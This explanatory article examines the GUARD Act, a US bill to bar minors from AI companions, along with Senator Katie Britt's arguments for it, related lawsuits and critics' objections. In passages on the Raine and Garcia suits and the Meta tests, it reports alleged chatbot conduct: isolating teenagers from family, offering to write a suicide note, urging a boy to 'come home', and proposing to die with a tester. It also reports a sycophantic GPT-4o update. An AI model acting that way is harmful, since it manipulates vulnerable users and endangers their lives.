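# Katie Britt's case for the GUARD Act and the response of its critics

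## The deaths, the lawsuits and the bill introduced in October 2025

The GUARD Act (Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act) is a bill in the United States Congress that would bar people under 18 from using AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship, romance or another personal or emotional relationship. It would also require providers to verify users' ages by something stronger than a ticked box or a typed birth date, and it would penalise companies whose chatbots sexualise minors or encourage suicide. Six senators introduced it as S. 3062 on October 28, 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a rewritten text in April 2026.

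Katie Britt, a Republican who has represented Alabama in the Senate since 2023, is one of the six and among the bill's main public advocates. She sits on the Judiciary Committee and had already sponsored bills on children and social media, including the Kids Off Social Media Act, which would keep children under 13 from having social media accounts.

Character.AI is the companion service at the centre of the debate. Its users chat with bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or build their own, and the replies often describe gestures and facial expressions, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). People also confide in general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Nearly a third of American teenagers say they use chatbots daily, according to a Pew Research Center study cited by Duffy in *Character.AI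 and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. One of the two deaths that did most to prompt the bill involved Character.AI, and the other involved ChatGPT.

### The Garcia lawsuit against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, in federal court. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which now employs both.

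Garcia alleged that her son formed a deep relationship with the service's chatbots and withdrew from his family. She also alleged that the company had no proper safeguards against this and that the platform did not respond adequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm. According to court documents that Duffy describes, he was messaging a chatbot in the moments before his death, and it encouraged him to "come home" to it.

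JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) describes the two main legal theories in her case, negligence and strict liability. To prove negligence, she would have had to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a court can hold a maker responsible for a dangerous product without proof of carelessness or ill intent. John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted by JURIST, argues that strict liability could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm, because courts see the injury but cannot weigh the benefits a system brings elsewhere.

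Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers what a chatbot produces. The judge rejected the argument and let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted. The ruling did not settle any facts, because at that early stage an American court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

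The case never reached trial, and no court has ruled on whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Garcia agreed to settle with all the defendants, according to a January 7, 2026 filing, and families in New York, Colorado and Texas agreed to settle four other cases. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the court papers gave no terms and that judges still had to approve the agreements. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. That period ended in April, and in October CNN still counted hers among the five cases that Character.AI had agreed to settle.

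Character Technologies then filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it is asking the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the court agrees, a buyer would generally not inherit lawsuits over the company's past conduct, and people with claims would have to seek payment from the proceeds of the sale.

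Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the consumer platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney is to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the intellectual property. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, 2026. Accounts of users under 18 would not pass to the new owner, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

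The bankruptcy's effect on Garcia depends on whether she had been paid by October, which is not public. If she had, it probably changes little for her. If Character Technologies still owed her money, she would have to wait with its other creditors. Google and the two founders, who joined the same settlement, are not part of the bankruptcy, however.

### The Raine lawsuit against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. It was the first suit of its kind against the company.

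The parents allege that ChatGPT became their son's "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from the people close to him. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become, but that the chatbot continued them because OpenAI put engagement and session length ahead of safety. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would test whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Raine and Raine demand a jury trial and bring seven claims. Four allege defective design and inadequate warnings, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and "survival", which continues the case that Adam himself could have brought.

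OpenAI first offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the filing. In its full answer in November 2025, the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product and that the company's liability was limited, Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

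These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can refer a user to a crisis line a hundred times and still encourage the user's suicidal thoughts in other messages. A jury would have to read the whole exchange and then decide the harder question of whether the chatbot caused the death. A long prior history of suicidal thoughts helps OpenAI on that question.

Adam cannot have used the GPT-4o update that people often cite as evidence in the case. He died on April 11, 2025, and OpenAI released the update later that month. The company withdrew it a week after its release, less than three weeks after Adam's death by the chronology in Lawdragon (2026), and described it as "overly supportive but disingenuous". The episode shows that OpenAI could misjudge how agreeable to make a chatbot, which is only indirectly relevant to his parents' argument.

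Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no verdict, settlement or trial date in the Raine case. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, and they focus particularly on children. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, also count a dozen earlier private suits by one advocacy group, Tech Justice Law, and its co-counsel. California's courts have combined many of those into one coordinated proceeding.

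### The Meta reports and the September 2025 hearing

In August 2025, while the Raines were preparing their suit, Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and removed them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to open an inquiry, and a group of senators from both parties sent Zuckerberg a separate letter demanding answers. The rulebook was evidence that did not depend on a grieving family's account, but it recorded only what the company permitted and could not show how often such conversations took place.

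Hawley chairs the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, which held a hearing on chatbots on September 16, 2025. Three of the five witnesses were parents. In written testimony that drew on her court complaint, Garcia (2025) said that her son spent his last months "being manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots" built to seem human and to keep children engaged. She asked for age verification, safety testing and an end to romantic or sensual chatbot conversations with children. Matthew Raine wanted OpenAI to guarantee that GPT-4o, the model his son had used, was safe, or to take it off the market. A mother from Texas, who testified as Jane Doe and whose son had harmed himself, objected that Character.AI had tried to force her case into private arbitration.

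The other two witnesses represented organisations. Robbie Torney spoke for Common Sense Media, a child-safety nonprofit that advises against companion chatbots for anyone under 18. Mitch Prinstein, of the American Psychological Association, wanted chatbots to disclose that they are not human and wanted the law to stop them from posing as licensed professionals. The bill introduced six weeks later included versions of most of these requests. No AI company testified, so the senators heard only the plaintiffs' side of lawsuits that were still open.

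### The launch and the question of who sponsored the bill

Senator Josh Hawley presented the GUARD Act at a press conference on October 28, 2025, with Britt, three Democratic senators and several parents. His office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), describes the parents as people whose children died or harmed themselves "at the direct prompting of AI chatbots". The families alleged this, but no court had found it to be true.

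The senators' announcement also includes two figures without sources. Hawley said that more than 70 percent of American children were using "these AI products". Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, said that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship". Murphy's is a much stronger claim, since teenagers can use a chatbot without replacing their friends with it.

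Britt's office calls her a "lead sponsor" of the bill. Formally, a Senate bill has one sponsor, the senator who introduces it, and those who sign on are cosponsors. The official text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), lists Hawley as introducing it "for himself" and for Blumenthal, Britt, Mark Warner, Murphy and Mark Kelly. Britt is therefore an original cosponsor, meaning she signed on from the first day, and the only Republican among the five. Press offices use such labels loosely. Warner's office put his name first when it announced the same launch in *Warner Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025).

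### What the introduced version would have required

Most of the duties in the bill as introduced in October 2025 apply to chatbots in general, and only the ban on use by minors is specific to companion chatbots.

The bill defines a chatbot as any online service or software that takes open-ended input, in ordinary language or other media, and produces new responses that its developer has not fully determined in advance. It exempts systems that give only "contextualized replies" and cannot talk about anything outside a narrow purpose. An airline's booking assistant would probably be exempt, but ChatGPT plainly would not. The bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is designed to encourage or facilitate" the simulation of friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication, or interpersonal or emotional interaction.

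Character.AI clearly fits that second definition. ChatGPT is less clear, because the answer depends on whether a general assistant is "designed to facilitate" interpersonal interaction. Under a narrow reading, the ban would not have kept Adam Raine from the product his parents blame, but a broad reading would keep teenagers from most of the chatbots they use for schoolwork. The committee rewrote both definitions in 2026.

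The rules on age apply to anyone who makes a chatbot available to people in the United States, whatever the size of the business, and they would work in this order:

- Every user, adults included, must have an account.
- On the day the law takes effect, the provider freezes all existing accounts. A user gets an account back only by proving his or her age.
- New users prove their age when they sign up. The provider then classes each person as a minor or an adult.
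- The provider re-checks verified accounts "periodically". The bill sets no interval.

Proof of age can be a government-issued identity document or another commercially reasonable method that reliably shows whether someone is an adult. A typed birth date does not count. A provider also may not infer that someone is an adult because they share an internet address or a device, such as a family computer, with an adult.

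If the age check identifies a user as a minor, the provider must block that user from all its AI companions. The bill makes no exception for parental consent and treats an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old the same. Minors could still use chatbots that are not companions.

Because these checks would produce a large store of sensitive records, the bill adds data-security duties. Providers may collect only the minimum data needed, must encrypt it in transit and protect it from unauthorised access, and may keep it no longer than is reasonably necessary to verify age or comply with the law. They may not sell, share or transfer it to anyone else. The bill lets a provider hire an outside firm to do the checking, but the ban on sharing has no stated exception for that firm. Periodic re-checks could also give a provider a reason to keep records that the retention rule is meant to make it delete.

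Chatbots must also tell every user, at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, that they are AI systems, not humans. They may not claim to be human when a user asks, or pose as a therapist, doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional. They must also state, at the start and at "reasonably regular intervals", that they do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

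The bill also creates two federal crimes. The first is designing, developing or offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of soliciting, encouraging or inducing minors to engage in, describe or simulate sexually explicit conduct, or to make or send images of it. The second applies the same standard to suicide, self-injury and imminent violence, whether physical or sexual. It covers chatbots that encourage, promote or coerce any of these, and it protects users of any age. Reckless disregard means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a company wanted or expected the harm. Both crimes carry a fine of up to $100,000 per offence and no prison term.

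The senators' summary of the bill is narrower than its text. According to the announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, the new crimes apply to companies that "knowingly" offer minors AI companions that solicit or produce sexual content. The bill's text also covers recklessness and applies to all chatbots, not only companions. The summary leaves out the suicide offence, although suicide was the main theme of the press conference.

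The US Attorney General could sue for civil penalties of up to $100,000 per violation of the rules on age checks, disclosure and the ban. State attorneys general could ask a court to order a company to stop violating them. The bill gives families no new right to sue, so a parent in Garcia's position would still depend on product-liability claims like hers. The bill would not preempt (override) any state law that protects users at least as well as it does. Companies would have 180 days from enactment to comply.

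## Britt's public arguments, September 2025 to August 2026

Britt has argued for the GUARD Act mainly by describing what parents have told her, and has said much less about how the ban and the age checks would work. Her arguments changed little between the September 2025 hearing and the summer of 2026.

### What she said and whom she named

Britt first commented on the subject after Reuters reported on Meta's rulebook. She wrote on X that letting bots hold "sensual" chats with children was "sick and twisted", according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Discusses Dangers of AI Chatbots*.

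At the hearing on September 16, 2025, Britt spoke as the mother of a 15-year-old and a 16-year-old and asked each witness to name one thing that AI companies or Congress should do. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, shows that two witnesses asked for what became the core of the GUARD Act. Garcia repeated her request for age verification to keep everyone under 18 away from chatbots, and Torney asked for "robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors".

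When the senators launched the bill on October 28, Britt argued that companies with such brilliant technology could surely stop it from talking to children about sex, drugs and self-harm. "This is not hard," she said, as quoted in Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt joins Senate colleagues on bill to protect minors* (2025). She challenged the companies to adopt everything in the bill that day and guessed that they would refuse because of "their bottom line".

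She gave her fullest account on December 28, in an interview with Jake Tapper on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025). She discussed the bill again at the committee's markup on April 30, 2026, and in an August 2026 interview with Jillian Michaels, a fitness trainer and podcast host. In November 2026, she and two Democrats introduced a separate bill on private arbitration, which also covers AI systems.

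In these statements, Britt never names Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine, or accuses Character.AI or OpenAI of causing a death. At the hearing she addressed Garcia and Matthew Raine by surname, but only to thank them or invite them to speak. On December 16, 2025, she and Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, sent letters to eight companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI. The letter to OpenAI, included in *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies* from Schatz's office, refers to reports of chatbots that "drafted suicide notes" without naming a child or identifying the chatbots.

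Other people usually supply the names, though Britt does name Meta and Snapchat. On CNN, Tapper introduced Garcia's testimony and brought up OpenAI and Character.AI. Two days after the September hearing, Hawley demanded documents from both companies and three others, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Britt speaks only of "parents" in the suicide cases, which avoids asserting facts that no court has found but makes her account harder to check.

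### What the parents' accounts can show

Britt's main argument is that Congress must act because parents have reported chatbots isolating their children and discussing suicide with them. She made it in most detail in the Michaels interview, excerpted in her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Joins Keeping It Real* (2026). She said that "too many parents" had described the same sequence to senators: a chatbot told the child to withdraw from the family, suggested suicide, explained how to do it and encouraged the child to go through with it.

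Much of this resembles Matthew Raine's testimony. He told the hearing that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from letting his family discover his plans and had offered to write a suicide note. Parents who have genuine, complete chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, and one such exchange is enough to prove that a safeguard failed.

The logs are weaker evidence of cause. Garcia and Raine both noticed their sons withdrawing, which could have been an effect of the chatbot or a sign of existing depression that led the boys to confide in it. The testimony also cannot show how common such cases are, because Congress hears from families who have suffered a disaster and not from those whose children used the same product without harm.

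Britt often adds national statistics on suicide, but they do not fill this gap. On CNN she said that one in three high school girls had considered suicide and 13 percent had attempted it, but she dated the figures to 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. She had used similar figures more fairly at the hearing, where she cited them to describe the harm from social media and called chatbots "an entirely new element".

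The sponsors' figures on how many children use chatbots also need correcting. Hawley's figure of more than 70 percent probably comes from a Common Sense Media survey. In his opening statement to the September hearing, Torney said that three in four teenagers "are already using" AI companions. When a senator asked him to repeat the figure, he said that three in four "have used" them, which includes teenagers who tried one only once.

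Britt repeated the stronger version, saying that three out of four children were using companions and that only 37 percent of parents knew. Torney's 37 percent, however, was the share of parents who know that their children use AI of any kind. Pew's figure on daily use, which Tapper cited, is a better guide to regular use, although it covers all chatbots, not only companions. Together the surveys suggest that most teenagers have tried a companion and that a substantial minority use some chatbot daily, but they do not show how many are harmed.

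Tests of the products give Britt's argument firmer support. Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine tested Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, with testers posing as teenagers. Torney told the senators that only about one in five conversations with obvious references to suicide led to appropriate help. In one exchange, the chatbot responded to a tester's suicidal message by proposing that they die together. Torney said The Washington Post had independently verified many of the findings.

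These results suggest that a widely available product has a recurring fault, which a few families' experiences could not establish. But the testers were looking for failures, and their figure describes how one company's chatbot responded in 2025, not how often real teenagers receive such replies. Common Sense Media was also campaigning for a ban on companions for minors. Meta had already dismissed tests of sexual conversations by another newspaper, The Wall Street Journal. A spokesman called that use of its chatbots "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", in a statement Senator Marsha Blackburn read at the hearing. That reply is weaker against the suicide tests, because a teenager could plausibly tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

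### Whether powerful machines can have reliable safeguards

At the April 2026 markup, Britt said that companies with "the world's most powerful machines" could make them guard against encouraging self-harm (Britt's office, 2026, *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee*). Her reasoning is that these companies have solved much harder problems, so they can build the safeguards and therefore should.

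A company that can build a powerful chatbot may still be unable to control what it says, however. Torney and Prinstein both told the hearing that chatbots learn from material across the internet, including sites that encourage self-harm. Developers have to stop a model from reproducing that material while keeping it useful for other purposes. They also have to make the model recognise a suicidal user who speaks indirectly or over many weeks. In her own letter to OpenAI, Britt wrote that companies may "struggle to predict and mitigate relatively well-understood risks", which is hard to reconcile with her claim that the task is "not hard".

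Matthew Raine offered better evidence for her premise when he told Britt that ChatGPT shuts down conversations on some politically sensitive topics and that OpenAI could make it do the same for suicide. If he is right, the company can at least make its chatbot refuse, but a good safeguard would also have to get help to a suicidal teenager.

Even if Britt is right that companies can make chatbots safe for teenagers, that supports design requirements and penalties better than it supports a ban. The law could require companies to make their chatbots safe and punish those that fail. The ban would keep a 17-year-old away from a companion even if its safeguards worked perfectly. It would be easier to justify if safeguards could not be made reliable, but that would contradict Britt's premise.

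Raine's answer at the hearing also suggested that protection should not depend on age. He called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and said he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old as it had talked to his son. Britt replied, "Completely agree with you." The bill's ban on companions for minors would not address his concern, but its suicide offence would, since the introduced version protects users of any age.

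In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) recommends parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Ambrose counts age verification and blanket bans among the ineffective approaches that lawmakers have carried over from social media.

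Two stronger arguments for a ban came up at the September hearing. Garcia said that chatbots in their current form were not safe for children, which would justify keeping children away until the companies could show otherwise. Prinstein, answering a question from Britt, said that time spent with a chatbot replaces the friendships through which adolescents learn to deal with other people. Better safeguards against suicidal content would not address that problem. Prinstein cited research linking the quality of those friendships to health and earnings 40 years later.

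But the research Prinstein cited is about human friendships, and it supports a ban only if chatbots displace them. He acknowledged that the long-term effects of AI needed much more study. When Britt asked for his main recommendation, he repeated his requests on disclosure and on chatbots posing as professionals, and asked for limits on the use of children's data and clear liability when AI causes harm, but not for a ban.

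Britt has said even less in defence of the age checks. On CNN she called for guardrails "that did not allow for minors to utilize these things", but did not explain how a company would identify minors or why adults should have to prove their age. Her office's *Youth Mental Health & Social Media Policy* describes the ban, the disclosure rule and the criminal penalties, but mentions age verification only in the bill's full name.

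In the Michaels interview, Britt summed up the bill as meaning that chatbots should not be able to teach children how to take their own lives. This describes the suicide offence but leaves out the more disputed measures. Knowles (2026), in *Britt outlines online safety agenda for kids*, described the bill to Alabama readers in much the same terms, without mentioning the ban or the age checks.

In the statements described here, Britt does not answer the objection that checking everyone's age threatens privacy. She could argue that a ban needs some form of verification because a child could otherwise get around it by typing a false birth date. But she would still have to show that the benefit outweighs the risk to adults' data.

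### Profit and voluntary action

Britt also argues that companies could protect children voluntarily but put profit first, so Congress has to compel them. At the launch, she guessed that they would not act on their own, which was partly wrong. By the CNN interview two months later, Character.AI had stopped letting teenagers chat with its bots, and OpenAI was introducing parental controls and age restrictions. Britt called these "steps in the right direction" but still wanted legislation.

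Character.AI's decision complicates Britt's argument because the company voluntarily did much of what the ban would require. But it acted more than a year after Garcia sued, its decision did not bind any competitor, and a company can reverse a voluntary policy. The record supports the claim that some companies act, but late and under pressure, which is more modest than Britt's statement at the launch that they have "never cared."

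Torney's experience with Meta fits that description. He said that when Common Sense Media shared its test results, only the company's crisis communications team responded, not its safety staff. McQue (2026) reports in NPR's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. This supports Britt's suspicion of the companies' motives but does not show that a ban would work better than a safety requirement.

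### The shop on Main Street

In her best-known comparison, Britt says that if "these things" happened in a shop on a main street in Alabama, "we would shut that store down". She concludes that online companies should face the same consequences as a shopkeeper.

Britt made the comparison on CNN while discussing sextortion (blackmail using sexual images) and online bullying, then applied it to pills containing fentanyl that teenagers had bought through Snapchat. She criticized Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. She said this "liability shield" covered social media companies and "to an extent" AI.

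Her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Joins CNN’s State of the Union* (2025) shortened the passage and cut its references to sextortion, bullying and Section 230. A reader of the press release, which is largely about AI, could easily think she was comparing chatbots to the shop. She used the comparison again in the Michaels interview, where it was also about drugs sold through Snapchat.

The comparison fits chatbots in one respect, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product, whereas a drug dealer on Snapchat is a user of the service. That makes the company more like the shopkeeper and weakens any claim to protection under Section 230.

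The comparison works less well in other respects. Selling fentanyl is already a crime, but a conversation about suicide can be harmful, harmless or helpful, depending on what the chatbot says. The GUARD Act would also leave companions open to adults and turn minors away, as a liquor store does, rather than shut the shop. Blackburn used the liquor store example at the September hearing, and it is closer to the bill than Britt's. It also raises the age-check question again, because a shop assistant can glance at a customer's identity card without keeping a copy.

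Britt's most recent proposal follows more directly from her point about accountability. On November 16, 2026, she joined Richard Blumenthal and Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, in introducing the Ending Forced Arbitration of Children Online Act. Yaffee (2026) explains in *Katie Britt to Big Tech* that the bill would let families go to court even if a platform's terms of service require private arbitration. It would cover claims of physical or psychological harm and misuse of personal data, and would apply to AI systems that minors use or are likely to use.

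Jane Doe, the Texas mother who objected to arbitration at the September 2025 hearing, said the terms her son supposedly accepted at 15 capped Character.AI's liability at $100. The new bill would help a family like hers get to court, where they would still have to prove their case. Unlike the GUARD Act's ban, the bill would not require anyone to prove their age.

### Delay in Congress and the origin of the bill

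Britt also argues that Congress has talked about protecting children online for years without acting, and that parents cannot wait any longer. She presents herself as one of those parents. "I don't have to ask people what it's like to raise kids right now," she told Tapper. "I am living it." When he asked whether the companies' money was affecting legislators, she said it was. On Fox News that month, she spoke of "the grip that Big Tech has on them", according to her office.

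The complaint about delay has some basis. Blumenthal reminded the September hearing that the Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors, by 91 votes to 3. The bill then stalled in the House, for which he blamed the technology companies. A long delay is a reason to pass something, but it doesn't show that this bill is the right one. Britt's experience as a mother helps her explain why parents struggle to keep up. At the hearing she described teenagers who need Snapchat to find out which uniform their team is wearing. But that experience doesn't show how often chatbots cause harm or whether age checks would prevent it.

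At the April 2026 markup of the GUARD Act, Hawley said that "in many ways, this bill started with a conversation" he had with Britt after a hearing on the subject. He recalled that Britt asked why Congress could never do anything to protect children and said that they needed a common-sense measure.

Hawley did not say which hearing he meant, but it was most likely the one in September 2025, since he introduced the bill six weeks later and Britt's question at that hearing had prompted the requests for age verification and a ban. His account comes from a tribute to Britt, his colleague, which her office published. In it he credits her with pressing for a bill but does not say who chose its provisions.

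## Objections to the first version from industry and civil-liberties groups

Critics of the introduced version focused on the age checks and the ban, the two parts of the bill that Britt has said least about. These critics include civil-liberties groups, free-market think tanks and technology trade groups, and most of them never mention her. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit, names her only in a list of the bill's sponsors in *A Surveillance Mandate Disguised As Child Safety* (2025).

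### Identity data and anonymity

To keep minors away from AI companions, the bill would make every adult prove their age too. EFF expects providers to collect government IDs, credit records or biometric data such as face scans, and warns that such collections attract hackers. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, called them a "massive honeypot" in a letter to the Judiciary Committee on April 23, a week before the vote.

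Hackers have already obtained documents that people handed over to prove their age. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord told The Record that about 70,000 users "may have had government-ID photos exposed". A contractor had been using the photos to review appeals about users' ages. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*, but Discord called their numbers false and part of an extortion attempt. Fortune (2026) reported that Discord blamed 5CA, a customer-support firm. According to the privacy company Proton, 5CA denied handling the IDs or being hacked but conceded that human error might have played a part.

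EFF also objects that the bill gives people no way to appeal if an age check wrongly classes them as minors. An appeal process would be fairer to them, but it could put their privacy at risk, since the photos exposed in the Discord breach came from appeals.

To address the privacy objection, the bill limits how age data can be collected, kept and shared. It also keeps the provider liable when an outside firm does the checking, which gives companies a reason to choose contractors carefully. These rules would reduce the amount of data available to steal but could not rule out theft. In the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *TPA Slams Age Verification for Chatbots* (2026), the group's research director argues that verifiers' databases have repeatedly proved vulnerable.

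EFF acknowledges the bill's data limits but argues that periodic re-checks undercut them, because a provider must either keep the data or collect it again. The bill's wording supports this argument. It lets a provider keep data to "maintain compliance with this Act", which a cautious company could read as permission to keep the documents indefinitely. Re-checking adults also has little benefit, because their status as adults does not change. It would mainly catch earlier mistakes and accounts that had passed to a child.

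Checks every few years would add much less risk than monthly ones, and the Attorney General could set an interval by regulation. The bill does not require users to verify again "each time the service is used", although on the day of the vote NetChoice's *Senate Judiciary Should Oppose Digital ID Mandate for Chatbots* claimed that it did, and The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* made a similar claim.

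Another clause could increase the amount of data collected. The U.S. Senate text requires each user to go through "each reasonable age verification measure" that the provider uses. Read literally, this requirement would make a company that wanted to offer a choice between an identity card and a face scan demand both from everyone.

Some of the critics' other descriptions exaggerate what the bill would do. NetChoice predicts in its letter that "government bureaucrats" would sift through the data. The Attorney General could subpoena records in an investigation, but the bill gives officials no routine access. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* warns of a "national identity database", but each provider would hold its own records.

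The data limits do much less to answer the objection about anonymity, because promptly deleting an ID would not reassure someone who is unwilling to show it. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Medill News Service that age verification "becomes a form of identity verification" and could affect someone asking about a sensitive medical issue. EFF adds that dissidents, undocumented immigrants and survivors of abuse often avoid services that make them identify themselves.

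A less intrusive age check might help. The bill does not specifically bar companies from estimating a user's age, although R Street's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* says it does. An estimate from a face scan might qualify if it were accurate enough, and it would not require the user's name. But EFF also objects to face scans, and the bill would still require every user to have an account.

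### How the definitions apply to a shop's chatbot

Days before the vote, EFF warned in *The GUARD Act Isn't Targeting Dangerous AI—It's Blocking Everyday Internet Use* (2026) that a shop's customer-service chatbot might turn away a teenager trying to return a purchase. That would depend largely on how the shop had built its chatbot.

Suppose a clothing shop's website has a chatbot for orders and returns. If the bot only offers menus and prewritten answers, the bill does not cover it, because the developer has fixed every response in advance. If a language model writes the replies, the bot meets the bill's basic definition of a chatbot, and the shop would have to rely on the exception for narrow-purpose tools, which EFF's post does not mention.

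The bill exempts a chatbot that meets two conditions. It must give only "contextualized replies", a phrase the bill does not define, and it must be "unable to respond" on topics outside a narrow purpose. A shop's bot that can discuss only orders and returns would probably qualify, so the shop would not have to check customers' ages and teenagers could use the bot to return purchases.

The result changes if the shop uses a general-purpose model and has only instructed it to stick to returns. If a customer can still get it to give advice about a breakup, it is hard to call the bot "unable" to discuss other topics. Every chat user would then need an account and proof of age.

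Even then, the ban would apply only if the bot were also a companion. EFF argues that a sympathetic reply such as "I'm sorry you're having this problem" could make it one. But the definition depends on what a chatbot "is designed to encourage or facilitate". Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) classes the GUARD Act's approach as "intent-based", meaning it depends on whether the developer designed or marketed the system to simulate a relationship. A shop that designed its bot to process returns therefore has a good argument that the bot is not a companion.

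EFF is more persuasive when it predicts how companies would react. "Interpersonal interaction" is a vague phrase and a violation could cost $100,000, so a shop might block minors to avoid the risk, even though the bill probably did not require this.

NetChoice overstates the bill's reach. It says visitors to an airline's or fast-food restaurant's website would have to prove their age if the site has a chat feature, even if they never intended to use it. The bill's account and age rules apply to people who use the chatbot, so the airline could put the check at the chat window and leave the rest of its site open. NetChoice also calls the bill a "wholesale ban on AI use for under-18's", although minors could still use chatbots that are not companions.

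The exception is harder to apply to homework helpers. *Congress Wants to Protect Kids Using AI* (Klein, 2025) reports that a Senate aide said the exception was meant to allow "well-made, safe chatbots" in education. Klein gives Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring bot, as an example of a tool that schools could apparently keep using. But a tutor that covers every school subject may not have a "narrow" purpose. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which students often use for assignments, clearly fall outside the exception, and the introduced version left unclear whether they were companions. The committee later narrowed the companion definition, as EFF acknowledged.

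The Reason Foundation is also concerned that a developer can commit the criminal offence on sexual content by recklessly offering a chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting minors, even if no child comes to harm. It wants a safe harbor, a rule that would protect developers who test their products and fix the problems they find. Such developers would already have a good defence against a charge of recklessness, but with a safe harbor they would know in advance what they had to do to be protected. This would matter most to small companies that cannot afford a long court case.

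### Free speech and three court rulings

NetChoice, R Street and others also argue that the bill violates the First Amendment. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that targets protected speech because of its content, so the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means to serve it. They apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass, to a law that burdens protected speech only incidentally. Such a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

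NetChoice relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court applied strict scrutiny, according to excerpts published by Teaching American History. It held that a state may protect children from harm but has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". California argued that games were different because players take part in the action. The majority disagreed, pointing out that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books also decide what happens. It also found that California's research showed correlation rather than causation.

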